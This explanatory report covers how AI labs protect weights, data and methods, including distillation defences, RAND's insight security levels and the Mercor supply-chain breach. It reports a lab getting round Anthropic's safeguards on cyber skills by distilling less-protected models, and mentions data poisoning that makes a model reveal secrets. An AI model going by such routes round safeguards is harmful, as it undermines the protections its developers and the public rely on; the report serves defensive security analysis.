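In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The methods include tighter control over how reasoning moves between accounts, and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

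These results come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate customers' requests blocked by mistake. The defences have also forced some developers to change their software, and Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

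Even a 99% reduction in exchanges may leave enough data to be useful. It would cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to 1.5 million, or about 15 billion tokens at Lambert's lower figure, which is nearly four times the amount Ho gives for distilling R1. The remaining text would be less valuable if it contained little reasoning, and a rival lab would have to choose its prompts more carefully. But the effect on its model is likely to be much smaller than the reduction in data.

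The defences offer a rough test of how much distillation matters. If Chinese labs depended heavily on Claude, the models they train after October should fall further behind, especially at the tasks they used Claude for. The test fails if they switch to copying another model, as Zhipu has already done once. It gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. The model it was developing, GLM-5.3, still became the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations, according to an American government centre's assessment cited by The Tribune.

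Companies have a reason to cooperate because a rival can switch to distilling whichever model is least protected. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to share information about suspicious activity, watch for unusual patterns of use, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. With this last measure, an innocent customer could get worse answers without knowing why. None of these measures fully addresses conversation logs that labs buy from other services, because the original users may have been legitimate, as Tom's Hardware points out.

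Restricting who can use a model is a stronger defence. Anthropic has not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Some attempts may have gone undetected, but a lab can't collect answers from a model it can't prompt. In February, Lambert thought no leading company would risk withdrawing its API, because selling access is so central to the business. As a compromise, Anthropic restricts its most capable models and continues to sell access to the rest.

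That compromise costs Anthropic sales of its best models, and its protection is incomplete. Lambert says frontier labs use internal models to write training data for the models they sell. Some of a restricted model's capability can then reach the public version, where distillers can copy it.

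## Which are harder to protect: weights, data or methods?

Methods are the hardest of the three to protect, because one person can memorise a method and pass it on in a conversation. Weights are the easiest in principle, because they form one very large file that few people need to access. Datasets and graders are in between. Their security depends partly on outside suppliers, one of which had a serious breach in 2026. Experts disagree about how many methods are worth protecting, because strict secrecy also slows research.

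### Size, location and access

The limit of one megabyte a second would delay the theft of weights for weeks, but it protects smaller assets much less. The table is based on an assumed four bytes per token.

| Asset | Size | Time to copy | Where it usually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training mix as large as Olmo 3's | 23.6 terabytes | 9 months | The developer's storage, though much of the text is public |
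| Weights of a large model | 2 terabytes | 23 days | Data centres |
| Worked examples, as many as Olmo 3's | 80 gigabytes | 22 hours | The developer's storage, sometimes also suppliers' |
| A 1,000-word description of a method | 6 kilobytes | Under a hundredth of a second | Code, documents, chat messages and people's memories |

Weights are also easier to protect because, as Brundage points out, almost all uses of a model, even by a company's own researchers, do not require direct access to them. Staff can send requests to a model that stays in the data centre, but researchers can't improve a method without knowing what it is.

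The size of a pre-training collection protects it less than the table suggests, because a rival can download much of the same text. The rival would still lack the method for selecting it. Post-training data is much smaller and harder to replace. It can also leak, because the specialists who write tasks and rubrics have to see them, and vendors may keep copies.

Theft can also make private tests lose their value to the owner, whereas a company whose weights are stolen can still use its model. If a rival steals the test questions and they spread online, later models may train on them, so the company can no longer trust the scores.

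### RAND's levels for protecting methods

RAND extended its work on weights to methods in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. The definition includes methods of cleaning and selecting data but excludes raw datasets, so it covers a rule for choosing web pages but not the chosen pages.

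They list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier report on model weights. The six new ones are drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered software libraries.

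Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop the matching class of attacker in RAND's scale for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the corresponding protection for weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | How it divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests | No formal division |
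| ISL2 | Security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels on documents, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for AI research | Formal compartments with lists of authorised members |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, reviews of publications | Encryption separates the compartments |
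| ISL5 | Government-style vetting, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site | Nobody works in more than one top compartment |

The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that people know only what their own work requires. Suppose a lab has ten valuable methods and 1,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking what they know each year. If everyone knows everything, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, and a single leak could reveal all ten methods. If a separate group of 30 people knows each method, each method has a 3% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is still 26%, but a leak would usually reveal only one method.

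This example assumes that people leak independently. A hacker who reaches a server holding all ten methods, or a manager who oversees them all, could undo most of the benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could also show one team's secrets to another.

Compartmentalizing research does little to protect a method that outsiders can infer from the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example. Brundage notes that DeepSeek's R1 used an approach similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier. DeepSeek may have worked out the details itself, but it already knew that such a model was possible.

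RAND's framework covers only the security a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker. RAND takes no position on which insights deserve protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. They consider it an open question whether the spread of methods that broadly improve AI helps or harms society.

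This restraint is reasonable, but it leaves companies with the hardest decision, which is how to classify their methods by sensitivity. ISL3 requires this classification, yet a company may not know which ideas matter until many people have tried them. The most valuable ideas can also be hard to guard, as with the transformer, whose central mechanism was simple enough to explain in a casual conversation.

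The 20 experts who advised RAND were mostly security specialists, and only one was listed under AI research. Their judgement is therefore more useful on how secrets leak than on how much the defences would hinder research. They agreed on the need to compartmentalise information and take basic precautions, but disagreed sharply over whether the strictest measures were worth the disruption.

### The Mercor breach

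The breach at the data vendor Mercor began with tampered software that thousands of companies used. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and obtained the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI models.
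2. On 27 March 2026, the group used those details to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM.
3. The altered versions collected passwords and access keys from computers that ran them. They were online for about 40 minutes.
4. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have Mercor's data and began auctioning it.

The gang claims much more than Mercor has confirmed. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the attack on LiteLLM had affected it but did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley* reports that Mercor's spokesperson did not say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

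Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of data. According to the gang's statements and court filings, this included 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Nearly three quarters of the claimed data was personal material, and none of the categories was customers' training data.

The stolen files could still reveal a lot about the labs. Nolan reports that samples on the gang's website appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets, which might discuss customers' projects. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have exposed how labs select data, instruct the people who label it and plan their training. Neither Mercor nor any lab has publicly confirmed that this information was exposed.

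Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment at first. Meta had still not resumed work in July, according to 茄子, yet Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier. Its other customers evidently thought the data was worth the risk, or couldn't replace it quickly.

No public evidence shows that a rival lab benefited from the breach. Someone may have bought the files secretly, but the effect would be hard to detect because rivals can buy similar data legally. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identified at least nine American companies that help Chinese labs develop better models. Chinese labs spend an estimated $500 million a year with such companies, but that figure covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese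 AI Lab Training* notes that there is no separate figure for RL environments.

Mercor itself has Chinese customers. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* summarises a Forbes report in which Mercor's chief executive says they provide less than 1% of revenue. That would be under $30 million of the $3 billion a year that Mercor claims. He denies helping customers copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. That criticism comes from the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which have competed with Mercor. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and wants more Chinese model developers as customers.

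The more suppliers a lab uses, the more likely a leak like this is. If it uses 12, and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Better security at the lab would not lower that figure. The lab can limit the damage by giving each supplier only a small part of its plans, but a supplier that serves several labs still puts all of them at risk.

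### Scale AI's lawsuit against Mercor

Data companies can also lose their own secrets when an employee leaves. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor the month before. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor.

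Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said that Ling had told the company about old documents in his personal Google Drive, but that Mercor had never accessed them. Mercor offered to have Ling destroy the files. Scale objected that this would destroy important evidence.

The complaint is one side's account, so it does not establish that Mercor used the documents. It also concerns business strategy more than training methods. But it describes a kind of leak that is hard to prevent, because people often change employers within the industry and a hundred documents fit easily in a personal account. Even an employee who deletes every file will remember some of the contents.

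### Whether to protect methods or weights first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that methods need the strictest protection years before weights do. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good, because far better models were coming. But he believed labs were already inventing the methods that would produce human-level AI, and that a method stolen early would still be useful when that AI arrived. He estimated that keeping such methods secret could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He also wanted work on weight security to begin immediately, because it would take years.

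Aschenbrenner's estimate depends on secrets lasting for years. He assumed that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year, so a tenfold advantage represents two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage represents four. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to ten months, which at his rate is equivalent to a 1.5- to 2.6-fold difference in compute. The gap may be short because secrets leak, as Aschenbrenner could argue, but it may also be short because rivals make the same discoveries or distil the leaders' models.

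Past progress does not show how valuable secrecy is, either. The two largest efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, came from published research. Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to matter more in future because leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. He also predicted in 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed with no publicly confirmed leak, but a successful theft might never become public.

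Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, agrees that methods are "a much harder payload to secure" because some are only a couple of lines of code. She adds that stolen methods could help an attacker sabotage the company that developed them. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people who want American labs to be able to adopt the strictest level of security within three years.

The main objection to her view is that a method can be easy to steal but hard to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and skilled engineers. Some methods are also large, such as training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code. These obstacles are a good reason to worry less about amateurs, but they matter little to a well-funded rival lab, which already has most of what it needs.

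Thiergart also thinks the usual remedy, the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes, would reduce productivity too much. Government security clearances are too slow for AI companies, and many of their technical staff are not American citizens. Her position is in tension with RAND's upper security levels, which rely on strict compartments and intensive vetting.

Brundage concludes that protecting weights is more realistic than protecting methods. He expects that protecting a large fraction of methods would cost too much, though he thinks some are worth protecting for a time. In his view, methods matter because they help people make better weights or use them more effectively, and making and using weights both require computing hardware, which is relatively easy to govern.

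The biggest problem with this approach is that a rival with enough chips could use stolen methods to train a model as good as the protected one, and securing the weights would then achieve very little. Brundage's advice is much stronger against a criminal group that cannot train a frontier model. What a company should protect first therefore depends partly on who it expects to steal from it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The lower levels for methods are mostly ordinary good practice and cost little, so Brundage's objection applies mainly to the upper ones. But a company that settled for level 2 would be accepting that a determined insider could probably take its methods.

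### What secrecy costs

Nobody has measured how much strict security slows AI research. Aschenbrenner uses a 10% slowdown as an example and argues that America would do better to keep 90% of its speed as an advantage than to have rivals steal everything. Brundage gives 50% as an example of a slowdown no company could accept.

Even a 10% slowdown sets a lab back 1.2 months a year. After three years, it would have lost 3.6 months of progress, which is most of a four-month lead. Secrecy would still help if rivals depended heavily on stolen methods, because they would slow down too. If rivals made most of their own discoveries, the lab's lead would shrink every year. A lab that tightened security alone would also fall behind competitors with weaker security, which is why Aschenbrenner wants every American lab to accept the slowdown.

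Some measures would also limit the use of AI in research. ISL4 rules out coding assistants that run on outside computers. A frontier lab could run its own model locally, but its suppliers and smaller competitors might not have a good enough model.

Secrecy also makes outside checking harder. Frontier labs already publish little about their training, and outsiders would have even less information if labs reviewed everything their staff published, as ISL4 requires.

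Benchmarks involve a similar trade-off. Anyone can inspect public tasks, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks can also end up in training data. Most FrontierMath problems are private, which better protects them from contamination, but few outsiders could look for the mistakes that eventually led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

An independent auditor could check a hidden test by examining a random sample of its problems. With faults in 42% of the problems, a sample of ten would have had a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.58^10) of including at least one faulty problem. A sample of 50 would have estimated the overall error rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, provided the auditor recognised every fault. The owner could then publish those 50 problems so that others could check the auditor's work, but would have to pay specialists to write replacements.
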